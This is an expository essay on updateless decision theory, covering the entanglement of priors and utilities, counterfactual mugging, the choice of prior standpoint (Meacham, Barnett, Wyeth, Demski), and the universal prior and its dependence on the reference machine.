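We could not separate an agent's probabilities from its utilities even if we knew every choice it would make. The expected utility of a policy π is the sum of P(w) · U(w, π) over worlds w, so a world's weight affects the ranking of policies only through its product with the utilities in that world. If we halve P(w) and double U(w, π) for every policy π, the ranking stays the same.

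Halving one weight makes the total less than 1. Dividing every weight by the new total repairs this and changes the expected utility of every policy by the same factor. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes the rule that probabilities add up to 1 as largely a convention.) In general, take any positive number c(w) for each world and let

P′(w) = c(w) · P(w) / Z and U′(w, π) = U(w, π) / c(w),

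where Z, which must be finite, is the sum of c(w) · P(w) over all worlds. Then

EU′(π) = Σ P′(w) · U′(w, π) = EU(π) / Z.

Z is a positive constant, so the two descriptions rank all policies alike. The counterfactual mugging gives an example with two worlds, in which refusing is always worth 0:

| Weight of asked branch | Weight of paid branch | Utility of handing over $100 | Utility of the prize | Expected utility of paying |
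|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | −100 | 20,000 | 6,600 |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | −50.25 | 1,000,000 | 4,950 |

The middle row comes from halving the weight of the paid branch, doubling its utilities and dividing both weights by 0.75. In the bottom row, the paid branch has a weight of 0.5%, but a dollar there is worth 100 times as much as in the top row, while a dollar in the asked branch is worth about half as much. All three agents pay, and they would still agree if Omega changed the amounts. The earlier threshold of 0.99% for the paid branch therefore applies only when a dollar has the same value in both branches.

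Betting odds reveal probabilities only under the same assumption. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two people, April and Autumn, deciding whether to fund AI alignment research. April thinks the research is 10% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. Autumn thinks it is 0.001% likely to work and that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion. Both calculate an expected value of 1 billion lives, so they make the same funding decisions. We might try to find out their probabilities by selling them a ticket that pays $1 if the research works. April should pay up to 10 cents for it and Autumn a thousandth of a cent, if a dollar is worth the same to them whether or not the research works. But if Autumn valued a dollar about 11,000 times as much in worlds where it works, she would pay 10 cents too.

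An agent can have weights on worlds only if its preferences satisfy Independence, a condition Dai discusses in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). Independence requires that what the agent prefers to happen in one world not depend on what happens in another. Suppose an agent receives an apple or an orange in each of two worlds, heads and tails. Under a weighted sum, the values of the two mixed outcomes, with a different fruit in each world, add up to the same total as the values of the two matching ones. The agent therefore can't prefer both mixed outcomes to both matching ones, as an agent that wants variety across worlds might. Dai's original formalism allows such preferences because its utility function covers the histories of all worlds together, but no set of weights can represent them.

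A reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* asked why the interpretation matters if it doesn't change behaviour. Dai answered that each interpretation suggests a different way to look for the right prior. The interpretation also matters because people treat beliefs as easier to get wrong than values. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would act on the preferences of an idealised humanity. It would correct people's false beliefs but show much more respect for their values. Such an AI would have to distinguish beliefs from values, which it could not do from people's choices alone.

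### The argument for caring

Dai also thinks that the caring reading fits UDT well. The argument from updatelessness has four steps:

1. After Omega asks for the money, an updateless agent still trades a loss in the asked branch against a gain in the paid branch, using the weights from its prior.
2. The agent's evidence rules out the paid branch, so a current belief in that branch would have a weight of zero.
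3. The weights that guide the agent are therefore not its current beliefs.
4. A number that determines how much an agent will give up in one world for a gain in another measures how much it cares about each, so the weights are degrees of caring.

Step 1 follows from the definition of an updateless agent. A bet supports step 2. Suppose that, just after Omega's request, someone offers the agent a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. The agent's answer affects only the branch where Omega asks for money, so the weight of the branch where Omega pays doesn't matter, and the agent will pay anything up to $1 for the ticket. It bets as if certain of tails but pays Omega as if heads still had half the weight. An updating agent uses a single probability for both decisions.

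Step 3 rules out current beliefs but not past ones. The agent may be acting on what it used to believe, like someone who keeps a promise after circumstances change. This explanation fits an agent that held the prior before the toss. But in Nesov's version, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed, so it may never have held those beliefs.

Step 4 is the weakest. Because choices determine only the product of weight and utility, it makes more sense to identify caring with the product than with P(w) alone. The step also leaves out the possibility that the weights are degrees of reality. If both branches are equally real, they remain so after an agent learns which one it is in, and the agent could keep its weights fixed for that reason. Updatelessness therefore doesn't favour caring over degrees of reality, and the choice between them has to rest on Dai's point about arbitrariness.

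Readers of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* also asked what ordinary probabilities mean under the caring reading. One suggested that giving heads a probability of one half means caring equally about the versions of yourself that see heads and those that see tails. Another called this bizarre, because people who care about living until tomorrow aren't certain they will, and if they were, they wouldn't fear buses. But wanting to survive is a preference about what happens within a world, not a weight on that world, so someone who wants to survive and cares about the worlds where a bus is coming has good reason to look before crossing.

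A third reader asked about an altruist who sees tails but still cares about people in the heads worlds. The reader suggested that a probability reflects both how much an agent cares about a world and how much the agent can influence that world. This agrees with the earlier calculations, in which a world keeps its weight but makes no difference to decisions that cannot affect it.

### Can caring weights be wrong?

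One commenter on Dai's post objected that if weights are preferences, a creationist and an atheist differ only in taste, and everyone might as well adopt a "wishful-thinking" prior that favours worlds where things go their way. Dai replied that people don't do this because the result would not reflect what they care about, which is also why they don't change their utility functions to give everything infinite utility. He asked whether a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real would make the commenter put all his money into lottery tickets. If not, the commenter already cares more about simple worlds than about worlds arranged to suit him. The commenter admitted that this was a good point.

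Dai's reply explains why few people have wishful weights, but it doesn't show that having them would be a mistake. Only an argument about values could show that. Dai thinks such arguments exist but are generally much weaker than arguments about what to believe.

Another reader asked whether the caring reading makes observed frequencies uninformative, such as coins landing heads about half the time. In most decisions it doesn't, because the agent makes the same predictions as an updating agent with the same prior, as with the urn. But the agent can't conclude from a record of tosses that its original weights were wrong. If the weights were beliefs, it could, though an updateless agent keeps its prior fixed on any of the four readings.

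A commenter on Benya's *I like simplicity, but not THAT much* (2014) took this objection further. The researcher Scott Garrabrant had proposed that all mathematically possible worlds exist, that no objective measure applies to them, and that he just cares more about the simpler ones. The commenter replied that suitable caring weights could rescue any theory. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter, and that everything physically possible happens somewhere, can defend the teapot by saying that they care most about the copies of themselves whose solar systems contain one. The commenter also imagined two groups whose priors favour different results in a huge collider experiment. The group whose favoured result did not occur could say that it had made no prediction and had only cared more about other worlds.

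Garrabrant accepted that there is no objective difference between his weights and those of the teapot believer. He compared this to morality, where killing is bad from his point of view and would still be bad if he changed his mind. He also said that if he discovered an objective measure, it would replace his own weights, not add to them. In the same discussion, Nesov argued that the weights differ between agents but still set a standard for the agent that has them. He thought our weights favour regularity because evolution eliminated priors that predicted the opposite of past experience, and admitted that he relied on his own preference for simplicity in accepting this explanation.

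Evidence still guides decisions in the collider case when the weights are caring weights. After the result, the losing group must base most of its decisions on the worlds where that result occurred, just as an updating agent would. But it never has to admit that it was wrong, so the experiment cannot settle its disagreement with the other group.

### One question or two?

Many people reconcile updateless and updating theories by saying that the two answer different questions. Updating theories identify the best act given what the agent now knows, and UDT identifies the best policy. Abram Demski argues against this view in *Coherent Care* and attributes it to Daniel Herrmann, based on their conversations. William MacAskill has similarly written that defecting can be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. Cole Wyeth would make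 the theory of acts and the theory of policies separate fields.

The view is plausible because someone who has just heard Omega's request can reasonably ask what to do now, and their current beliefs, utilities and options seem to be enough for an answer. Demski calls this combination a decision-point. He says that people who regard decision theory as a source of advice typically treat the decision-point as the entire problem.

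He objects that a decision-point can describe a situation its agent could never be in. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Under causal decision theory, anyone who enjoys smoking should smoke. But if all the theory's followers smoke whether or not they have the lesion, smoking is no sign of cancer among them, and the statistics in the story cannot apply to them. The agent's beliefs in the story are still coherent, so examining the decision-point does not reveal the fault.

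Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a process, possibly involving chance, that takes a complete decision procedure and produces a world. The process can consult the procedure at several decision-points, including hypothetical ones. In transparent Newcomb, for example, an agent can see inside two boxes, and the small one always contains money. Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one. An agent that would take both never sees a full large box, but the problem is still defined for it, because Omega consults the procedure at that hypothetical decision-point and leaves the large box empty.

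A problem is observation-calibrated for a procedure if the agent's beliefs at each decision point match the true probabilities, conditional on what it observes there. The condition does not apply to observations with probability zero, so transparent Newcomb is calibrated for the agent that takes both boxes. The smoking lesion is not calibrated for the causal agent. When a problem is calibrated for two procedures, Demski compares their average utility. Agents that would leave the small box do better in transparent Newcomb, and agents that pay do better in the counterfactual mugging. He concludes that the two theories answer the same question and that UDT answers it better.

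Someone who thinks there are two questions can reply that average utility evaluates procedures, so the comparison assumes that the question about policies comes first. The comparison gives someone who has already lost the toss no reason to care about the average.

Demski also considers a stricter condition, which requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate even inside Omega's hypotheticals. An agent that sees a full box must then allow that Omega may only be imagining it, much as the agent in the mugging might suspect that it is a copy. Such an agent has the information it needs to choose well even if it updates. Demski prefers the observation-based condition, which favours UDT, mainly because it seems to cover more problems, but he says he could come to regard the two as equally expressive.

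The philosopher David Lewis rejected such requirements. He granted that a fully rational agent could never face some of the standard problems, but thought decision theory should also advise people who know themselves less well. Demski answers that designers don't add flaws on purpose, and that it is unfair to judge a theory by what it recommends to an agent with the wrong information. He concedes that real agents can be deeply mistaken and that Bayesian updating does not guarantee calibration.

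Demski's most important argument is about what an agent is. The parts of an animal serve common purposes. For example, the heart pumps blood, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He infers that good advice should not make an agent's decisions conflict with each other. One way to make this precise is to require Pareto-optimality, which means that no other procedure would better satisfy the preferences at one decision-point without satisfying those at another less well.

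This requirement rules out refusing in the symmetric mugging, even for an agent that cares only about its own branch, because paying on both sides gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. In Nesov's original problem, an agent that pays loses $100 in the branch where it is asked to pay. If the decision there concerns that branch alone, refusing is also Pareto-optimal, so the requirement doesn't rule it out.

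Demski leaves room for both answers by letting the agent be uncertain about what it should care about. He groups worlds by what they imply about what the agent should care about and requires Pareto-optimality across the groups. A single group containing every world gives ordinary UDT. If worlds with different toss results fall into different groups, the agent may refuse Omega because "it wants its utility in the real world". Demski presents full updating as the extreme case in which every fact affects what the agent should care about, but he says the details are unfinished. Even in that case, Pareto-optimality would forbid the agent from refusing in the symmetric mugging, whereas a plain updating agent refuses.

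Demski also acknowledges a drawback of UDT. Evidential decision theory requires only the information in a decision-point, and causal decision theory requires causal information as well. UDT requires a prior, which a decision problem as he defines it does not include, so the agent or its designer has to supply the weights. UDT therefore gives an optimal procedure for each observation-calibrated problem, but no single procedure that is optimal for all of them.

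## Whose prior, and from what moment

If an agent or its designer has to supply the weights on worlds, one of them must also decide what information the weights reflect. An agent's knowledge changes over its lifetime, and its designer may know things it doesn't. An updateless agent needs a single prior, and priors that reflect different states of knowledge can favour different policies.

The four obvious choices of prior are those of someone who has observed nothing, the agent's maker, the agent when it comes into existence, and the agent when it adopts updateless decision theory (UDT).

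### One mugging from four standpoints

Suppose a programmer writes an agent's program on Monday. On Tuesday, Omega tosses a fair coin for a counterfactual mugging, with the usual $100 request after tails and $10,000 prize after heads. The agent starts running on Wednesday. It knows a good deal about the world, including the rules of Omega's game, but not how the coin landed. On Thursday, Omega announces that the coin landed tails and gives the agent until Saturday to pay. On Friday, the agent reads about UDT and adopts it.

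| Standpoint | What is known about the coin | Weight of the paid branch | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | Nothing, not even that Omega exists | Whatever the prior assigns | Depends on the prior |
| Maker, on Monday | It is fair and still to be tossed | 1/2 | Pay |
| Agent at creation, on Wednesday | It is fair and has landed | 1/2 | Pay |
| Agent at adoption, on Friday | It landed tails | 0 | Refuse |

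The maker and the newly created agent favour the same policy, even though the coin lands between Monday and Wednesday. Each weights the paid branch by what it knows about the toss, not by whether the toss has happened. By Friday the agent knows the result, so it expects to lose $100 by paying. It would still pay in a later game with a new coin, because it would expect that policy to gain $4,950.

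If the agent reasons from total ignorance, whether it should refuse Omega depends on how much weight its prior gives to beings like No-mega, which reward agents for refusing Omega. The agent can't use its observations to settle these weights, because reasoning from total ignorance means setting aside everything it has observed.

An earlier standpoint can be better informed than a later one. If Omega had tossed the coin on Sunday and told the programmer the result, the programmer's weights would favour refusing to pay. An agent that started on Wednesday without knowing the result would still favour paying.

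### Meacham's initial credences

Christopher Meacham reached a similar rule in a different way. His *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) responds to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had defended standard decision theory in cases where it leads to disaster. In one of these, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The pieces are worth 1 in total, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9.

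Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself in advance to stopping. Meacham answers that an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem, and that doing well there does not excuse doing badly here. He also describes a rule that avoids the disaster without any binding. His cohesive decision theory tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do. It ranks strategies, which assign an act to every combination of credences (degrees of belief), utilities and options, by

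CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w).

Here ic(w : s) is the agent's initial credence in world w on the supposition that she follows strategy s, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w. The supposition can be causal or evidential. On the evidential version, an agent who initially gave Omega's coin an even chance of landing heads or tails will pay after it lands tails.

The formula fixes the agent's values at the same moment as her beliefs. Someone who once valued only happiness and now values only money would have to keep promoting happiness. Meacham therefore offers a version that uses current utilities and averages over what the agent now thinks her initial credences might have been. Suppose she is 60% sure that she first gave heads a probability of 1/2, and 40% sure that she gave it 0.1%. Paying is then worth 0.6 × 4,950 − 0.4 × 89.90, or about $2,934.

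Some people objected to Meacham's cohesive rule because they thought an agent should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. He replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means what standard decision theory recommends. The case for the rule is that it gives better answers in problems like Eve's. But he admits that it also has odd results. Under the rule, an alcoholic should go to a bar she likes even if she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

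Meacham is less sure which credences should count as initial. Using the agent's first credences seems arbitrary to him, since one could equally use her last. Her first credences may also contain the information that causes the trouble. If the programmer had built the result of the toss into her starting beliefs, she would refuse Omega's request even when judging by those beliefs. Meacham prefers to use ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have if she had no evidence. Another option, which he credits to Dennis Whitcomb, is to use the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation.

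### What an ur-prior might be

Philosophers mostly use ur-priors to explain how beliefs should change. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, traces the idea back to the 1950s. On this account, an agent's credences at any time should equal

up(· | E),

where up is the ur-prior and E is all the evidence the agent has at that time. Ordinary conditioning starts from the agent's previous credences instead. The two rules differ if, for example, someone learns that a coin landed heads and then forgets. Ordinary conditioning keeps them certain of heads, but the ur-prior rule returns them to 1/2, because the result is no longer part of their evidence.

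An updateless agent could use the same function without conditioning it on E. Meacham lists four things that philosophers have taken an ur-prior to be, and they imply different standpoints:

| Reading of the ur-prior | Standpoint for an updateless agent |
|---|---|
| The credences the agent should have with no evidence | Total ignorance |
| The agent's initial credences | Creation |
| The agent's evidential standards | The present, but without its evidence |
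| Any function that plays the right role over time | Not always a definite one |

An agent's evidential standards determine how strongly it takes any body of evidence to support any hypothesis, and they can change. Suppose two theories fit all the evidence, but one is simpler and the other unifies more phenomena. A scientist may come to value unification more and shift her credences without learning anything new. If an updateless agent took its prior from its current standards, it could correct a foolish early view about coins without taking into account how Omega's coin landed. Meacham favours an account of belief change based on evidential standards.

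The last reading can fail to settle whether to pay the mugger. Suppose an agent has known for as long as it has existed that the coin landed tails. An ur-prior that gives heads 50% favours paying, while one that gives heads 0.5% favours refusing. Yet both may produce the same credences at every moment of the agent's life, because conditioning on tails removes the difference.

Objective Bayesians think everyone has the same ur-prior, while subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to differ. If there is one objective ur-prior, we can use it to rank strategies for all possible agents together, without having to decide whose prior to use. Meacham sketches a theory of this kind.

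### Where a policy begins

An agent might instead imagine choosing at an earlier time without giving up everything it knows. Barnett defends this approach in an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. Barnett argues that ur-priors discard facts that matter to the decision, and proposes policy-based causal decision theory, under which an agent compares the causal effects of being the kind of agent that takes each available act.

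Barnett considers three problems for theories that choose policies:

- An agent may control its acts but not its policy. Barnett replies that an agent free to choose its act in every problem is in effect choosing a policy.
- Asking what would have happened under a different policy may seem to change the problem, since the agent is already in the middle of it. Barnett replies that the theory still recommends an act for the problem at hand, and only evaluates it differently.
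- Such theories seem to require an agent to act as if it had made every commitment worth making, even if it didn't.

A gym membership illustrates the last of these problems. It costs $600 and is worth $550 to a customer, but anyone who preregistered last year gets $100 off. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. Suppose the customer can't remember whether she preregistered and thinks the probability that she did is p. Her expected gain from joining is 50p − 50(1 − p) = 100p − 50 dollars, so she should refuse if p is below one half. But if she carries out her part of last year's best plan, she will join whatever p is.

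Barnett's solution is to limit the policy to the act the agent is now deciding on. If the customer is unsure what she did last year, she should treat it as a fact about the world, not as part of her choice. The theory then gives the same answer as ordinary causal reasoning.

Barnett also discusses Derek Parfit's story of a man who takes a drug that makes him irrational, so that a robber's threats have no effect on him. By ordinary standards, taking the drug is rational. Barnett thinks the man's actions under the drug are rational too, because they are part of the best plan.

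Barnett says a policy begins with the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this is the original source code, even if someone wrote it on a napkin. Barnett doesn't go back further because, in a deterministic universe, the first state of the universe would already settle every agent's policy. An agent doesn't control that state or the researcher who wrote its program.

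This starting point also affects which other agents share the policy. Suppose a professor writes an algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build an agent that follows it. The policy begins on the whiteboard, so in a prisoner's dilemma each agent can treat its choice as settling what both of them do. But if the professor only tells the students to use their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm, there are two separate policies and neither agent's choice affects the other's.

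Barnett tells the agent to ignore what it learns about events that happen after its policy starts and before it acts. In the example, the policy starts on Monday and the coin lands on Tuesday, so the agent pays. If Omega had tossed the coin on Sunday, this rule would give the agent no reason to ignore the result. Barnett admits finding no compelling argument for ignoring the result in the mugging itself, and relies instead on Parfit's hitchhiker, where a traveller gets a lift if she will later ignore the fact that she has reached safety.

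### The case against an early prior

Cole Wyeth asked many updateless decision theorists how far back an agent should go for its prior, and found that they disagreed. The strongest view, according to his *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, is that the agent should go back as far as possible, even to before it existed, because others may have studied its program when deciding whether to create it.

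Wyeth objects that a standpoint this early contains only what pure reason can supply, so it greatly magnifies any error in the prior, and later evidence may never correct that error. He isn't sure any prior would be safe to use this way unless it already contained near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

A defender could say that every mathematically possible universe is real, and that an agent reasoning from ignorance does well across all of them. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe this, and adds that agents that care only about our universe should outcompete other agents here. If the prior instead measures how much an agent cares about each universe, the other universes don't need to be real, but this doesn't address his point about competition.

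He finds it more sensible to start from the agent's creation, or shortly afterwards, when it knows the basic facts about its universe. The agent could make its commitments at that point, but no real agent can think through every possible commitment at once, so it would have to work out later what it would have committed to.

Wyeth's own alternative is to choose policies using everything the agent currently knows. The agent applies evidential decision theory (EDT) to policies instead of single acts and commits to the best one. LessWrong writers call the result "Son of EDT". Such an agent will pay in Omega's game if it considers the game on Wednesday and commits to a policy then, but will refuse if it first considers the game on Friday. Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask only that an agent do well in problems it anticipated.

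Wyeth acknowledges that this proposal can bring back the problem it was meant to solve. An agent that can modify itself may start doing so at its creation, when it knows almost nothing. He replies that giving a new agent this power is unsafe under any decision theory. He adds that the agent may need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to change itself, and it could then use what it had learned. Even so, he accepts that it might make a series of increasingly obscure modifications and end up with a policy that is hard to understand.

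### What stability can show

Supporters of a fixed prior can cite these modifications in its favor. On Wednesday, an updating agent wants to make sure it will pay if the coin turns out to have landed tails, so it has a reason to change how it will decide later. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent has no such reason. They say that an agent at one time trusts itself at another time if it would not prefer to modify the decision it makes then.

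Their simplest theorem concerns UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy in a single calculation. For any policy π that includes self-modification, let eff(π) be a policy with the same outward behaviour but no self-modification. They assume that the world is fair, in the sense that only outward behaviour affects expected utility. Then, under a prior p,

E_p(u | π) = E_p(u | eff(π)),

so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles everything at once, which leaves no separate later decision for it to trust. A realistic agent must be able to trust its later decisions without predicting exactly what they will be.

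They therefore turn to UDT1, which chooses an act for one observation at a time. Under the fairness assumption, UDT1 also has no strict preference for self-modification if it has no trouble coordinating its own choices. This means that whenever some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each act in that policy must look at least as good as the agent's own act when the agent considers it separately. This condition excludes cases like the two copies that both choose option A and get nothing, but it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions deserve trust, which is what the theorem should explain.

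A further theorem gets the same result for an agent that knows it will follow UDT1 but not which acts it will choose. It replaces the earlier assumptions with four others:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and cannot force further modifications.
- Modifying a response is worth the same as appearing to modify it when the agent would have responded that way anyway.
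- The agent expects the choice it will make elsewhere to be worth at least as much as the best choice it could name now.
- The best response to one observation is the same whether the agent considers it alone or together with its best unmodified response to another.

Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe. They compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

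All of these theorems hold the prior p fixed, and none requires it to be a good one. An agent that gives the paid branch a weight of 0.5% and refuses Omega can be as stable as one that gives it 50% and pays. An agent could even adopt Friday's beliefs as its permanent prior and be stable from then on. Stability is therefore a reason to stop changing the prior, but not to choose an early one, and it does not address Wyeth's worry about errors.

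Demski and colleagues share some of that worry. They describe the starting beliefs of an agent with limited computing power as "terrible", and they want to reduce the damage with better information. A version of counterfactual mugging shows when better information can help. A coin's bias is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and Omega shows the agent some trial tosses before the real one. Omega then asks for $10 if the real toss lands heads, or may pay $100 if it lands tails.

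Suppose Omega bases the prize on what the agent would do after seeing the same trial tosses. The agent should then pay if the probability of heads, given those tosses, is below 10/11. Ten heads in ten trials raise this probability to 11/12, so the agent should refuse. It reaches the same answer whether it reasons from its beliefs before the trials or after them.

Now suppose Omega averages over all the trial results the agent might have seen, and pays the prize with a probability equal to the total probability that the agent would hand over $10. If a set of results has probability r, paying after it adds 0.5 × 100r = $50r to the expected prize and costs at most $10r, so judged from before the trials, the agent should pay even after ten heads. Judged from just after ten heads, paying costs about $9.17 and adds only about $0.76 to the expected prize, so the agent should refuse. The choice between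 these standpoints matters only if Omega ignores the actual trial results when it awards the prize.

### Is there a correct prior?

Even after choosing a moment, the agent may have no agreed way to set the weights. Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a mathematical theory of learning agents, holds that priors are subjective. She expects a correct class of equivalent priors to exist, but no prior in it to be uniquely correct. She compares this to the universal prior, which varies with the programming language used to describe worlds, though any two versions differ by at most a constant factor.

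Kosoy also argues that no prior is best in every universe. Agents with a given prior are likely to do well in universes drawn from that prior, but agents with a different prior will do better in others. For an AI that serves a person, she proposes that the AI learn that person's prior. The AI would need a prior of its own to begin learning, and she suggests one that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. She expects any reasonable way of measuring length to lead to similar results.

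A constant factor between two priors usually matters little to an agent that keeps learning, because evidence can outweigh it, but it can matter a great deal in the mugging. Suppose one prior gives the paid branch a weight of 50% and another gives it 0.5%. Those weights differ by a factor of 100, and the weights on the asked branch, 50% and 99.5%, differ by a factor of about two. The two priors could still lead to opposite policies, so knowing the right class of priors would not tell an updateless agent whether to pay.

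Wei Dai told Kosoy that he would find it "pretty unsatisfying" if the choice of prior in her theory were subjective or arbitrary. In 2009, he leaned towards the caring reading, but he has since asked where such preferences are supposed to come from. Kosoy replied that she couldn't see what was missing from her account. To show that one prior is better than another, Dai would need to compare how they perform across universes. Unless one prior does at least as well as the other in every universe, comparing their average performance would itself require weighting the universes.

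## The universal prior

The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives every computable world a positive weight that halves with each extra bit in the program that describes the world.

Many Bayesians think no rule can determine which prior to use. On the orthodox view, as described in *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), rationality requires coherent beliefs and proper updating but leaves the choice of prior open, so every prior contains assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. Solomonoff's prior seems to need only one assumption, that a computer program could generate the world.

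### Weights from program length

Choose a reference machine, a computer that can run any program, and write its programs as strings of 0s and 1s. No program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where each one ends. If we choose the bits by tossing a fair coin, the machine will read a particular program of n bits with probability 2^−n. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so they can serve as weights. The weight of a world w is

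P(w) = Σ 2^−|p|,

where the sum runs over every program p that produces w, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The shortest such program contributes the most. Its length, K(w), is the complexity of w, so P(w) is at least 2^−K(w). If we ignore the longer programs, a world that takes ten more bits to describe than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

Solomonoff used weights like these to predict sequences of observations. The weight of a sequence is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. Suppose an agent has seen 01 repeated ten times, and only two programs produce output that begins this way. One has 12 bits and repeats 01 forever, while the other has 30 bits and prints these twenty digits followed by endless zeros. The odds that the pattern continues are 2^18 to 1, or about 262,000 to 1.

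Sterkenburg gives the guarantee that makes the universal prior attractive. A forecast's logarithmic loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If a computable forecasting method has a weight of 2^−n in the mixture, the mixture's total loss exceeds that method's by at most n bits, on any sequence of any length, because the mixture gives the observed sequence at least 2^−n times the probability that the method gives it. So a forecaster that starts with the universal prior will eventually do about as well as any computable rival, although no program can compute its forecasts exactly.

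### From observation sequences to worlds

An updateless agent needs a prior over worlds, not just over observation sequences. Suppose Omega's coin lands tails in two possible worlds. In one, Omega would have paid the $10,000 after heads, and in the other it is lying. A forecaster can treat these worlds as one hypothesis because the agent sees exactly the same things in both, but an updateless agent has to distinguish them because the two kinds of Omega call for different policies.

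AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, has a prior that partly meets the needs of updateless decision theory. AIXI alternates between acting and receiving a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Its prior covers environments, which are programs that take the agent's actions so far and give probabilities for the next percept. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines this interactive prior separately from the universal prior over sequences.

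An environment determines what would follow from actions the agent does not take, but it responds only to the actions it receives. After heads, Omega's prize depends on what the agent would have done after tails, and the environment has not received that action. At best, the environment can contain a fixed prediction that the agent's policy does not affect. More generally, AIXI is not part of the world it models, and this problem motivates the alternative framework in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Dai's world programs avoid the problem in the mugging because they contain the agent's decision procedure and whatever Omega uses to predict it.

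A program can also forecast well without describing a world. In a comment under Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), a supporter of the universal prior suggests limiting it to programs that are short enough and fast enough to run. The guarantee still holds against any rival within the same limits. Another commenter objects that simulating our universe takes far too much computation to fit within them, so the remaining programs would be predictive shortcuts rather than descriptions of reality. The first commenter accepts this because he only wants a working predictor. It would be a problem for an updateless agent that cares about what happens in its worlds, because the limited prior would no longer contain the worlds its preferences are about.

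In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai proposes an even wider domain than computable worlds. He thinks a general decision theory should take as its default Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He argues that we can't rule this multiverse out, and that we may also care directly about mathematical structures, whether or not they exist physically. The agent would then have preferences over conjunctions of sentences in set theory, and would "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai says this requires general solutions to two open problems, how to handle uncertainty about mathematics and how to translate vague human preferences into preferences about mathematical objects.

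A prior over programs is easier to construct, but it leaves out the worlds that no program can generate. These worlds must be infinite, since a program can list any finite history bit by bit. One example is a world with a device that correctly determines, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. We don't know that our world is computable. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

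A forecaster can reasonably reply to Schervish that, even if nature is not computable, the universal prior will predict about as well as any computable method can. But this does not help an updateless agent decide what to give up for the sake of an uncomputable world. If Omega would pay the prize only in such a world, the prior gives the prize zero weight, so the agent should refuse to pay even a cent.

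### Worlds that stop partway

Some programs produce the beginning of a history and then run forever without adding to it. No algorithm can identify and remove them all, so the prior has to include them. As a result, the weights of the possible continuations of a history may add up to less than the weight of the history itself.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest that the missing probability, which can be read as the chance that the agent dies, could equally represent total ignorance about what comes next. An agent can then consider every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations, and value a policy by whichever gives the worst result.

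The choice can change which policy is best, as one of their examples shows. At each step the agent chooses action 1, for a reward of 1, or action 2, for a reward of 2. Action 2 also has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step t is multiplied by 2^−t.

| What the missing probability means | Always choose 1 | Always choose 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
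| Ignorance, valued at the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |

The second row has these values because every reward in this example is at least 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every remaining step. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would be no better than death, and the two rows would be identical.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. They also admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. The designer of an updateless agent faces the same choice and has to specify how good a world is if its program stops partway, because the universal prior gives such worlds weight without assigning them a value.

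### What changes with the machine

Program lengths depend on the reference machine, because a world that is easy to describe in one programming language may be awkward to describe in another. The invariance theorem limits the difference. Suppose that machine U can run any program written for machine V if we put an interpreter of c bits in front of it. Then, for every world w,

K_U(w) ≤ K_V(w) + c.

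U therefore gives w at least 2^−c times the weight that V does. An interpreter in the other direction gives a similar bound with its own constant. Neither constant depends on the world, so switching machines changes every weight by at most a constant factor.

A constant factor does little harm in forecasting. The total loss of a forecaster using U exceeds that of a forecaster using V by at most c bits. If c is 1,000, the average excess over a million forecasts is at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives this kind of convergence as the usual answer to the complaint that the prior depends on the choice of machine.

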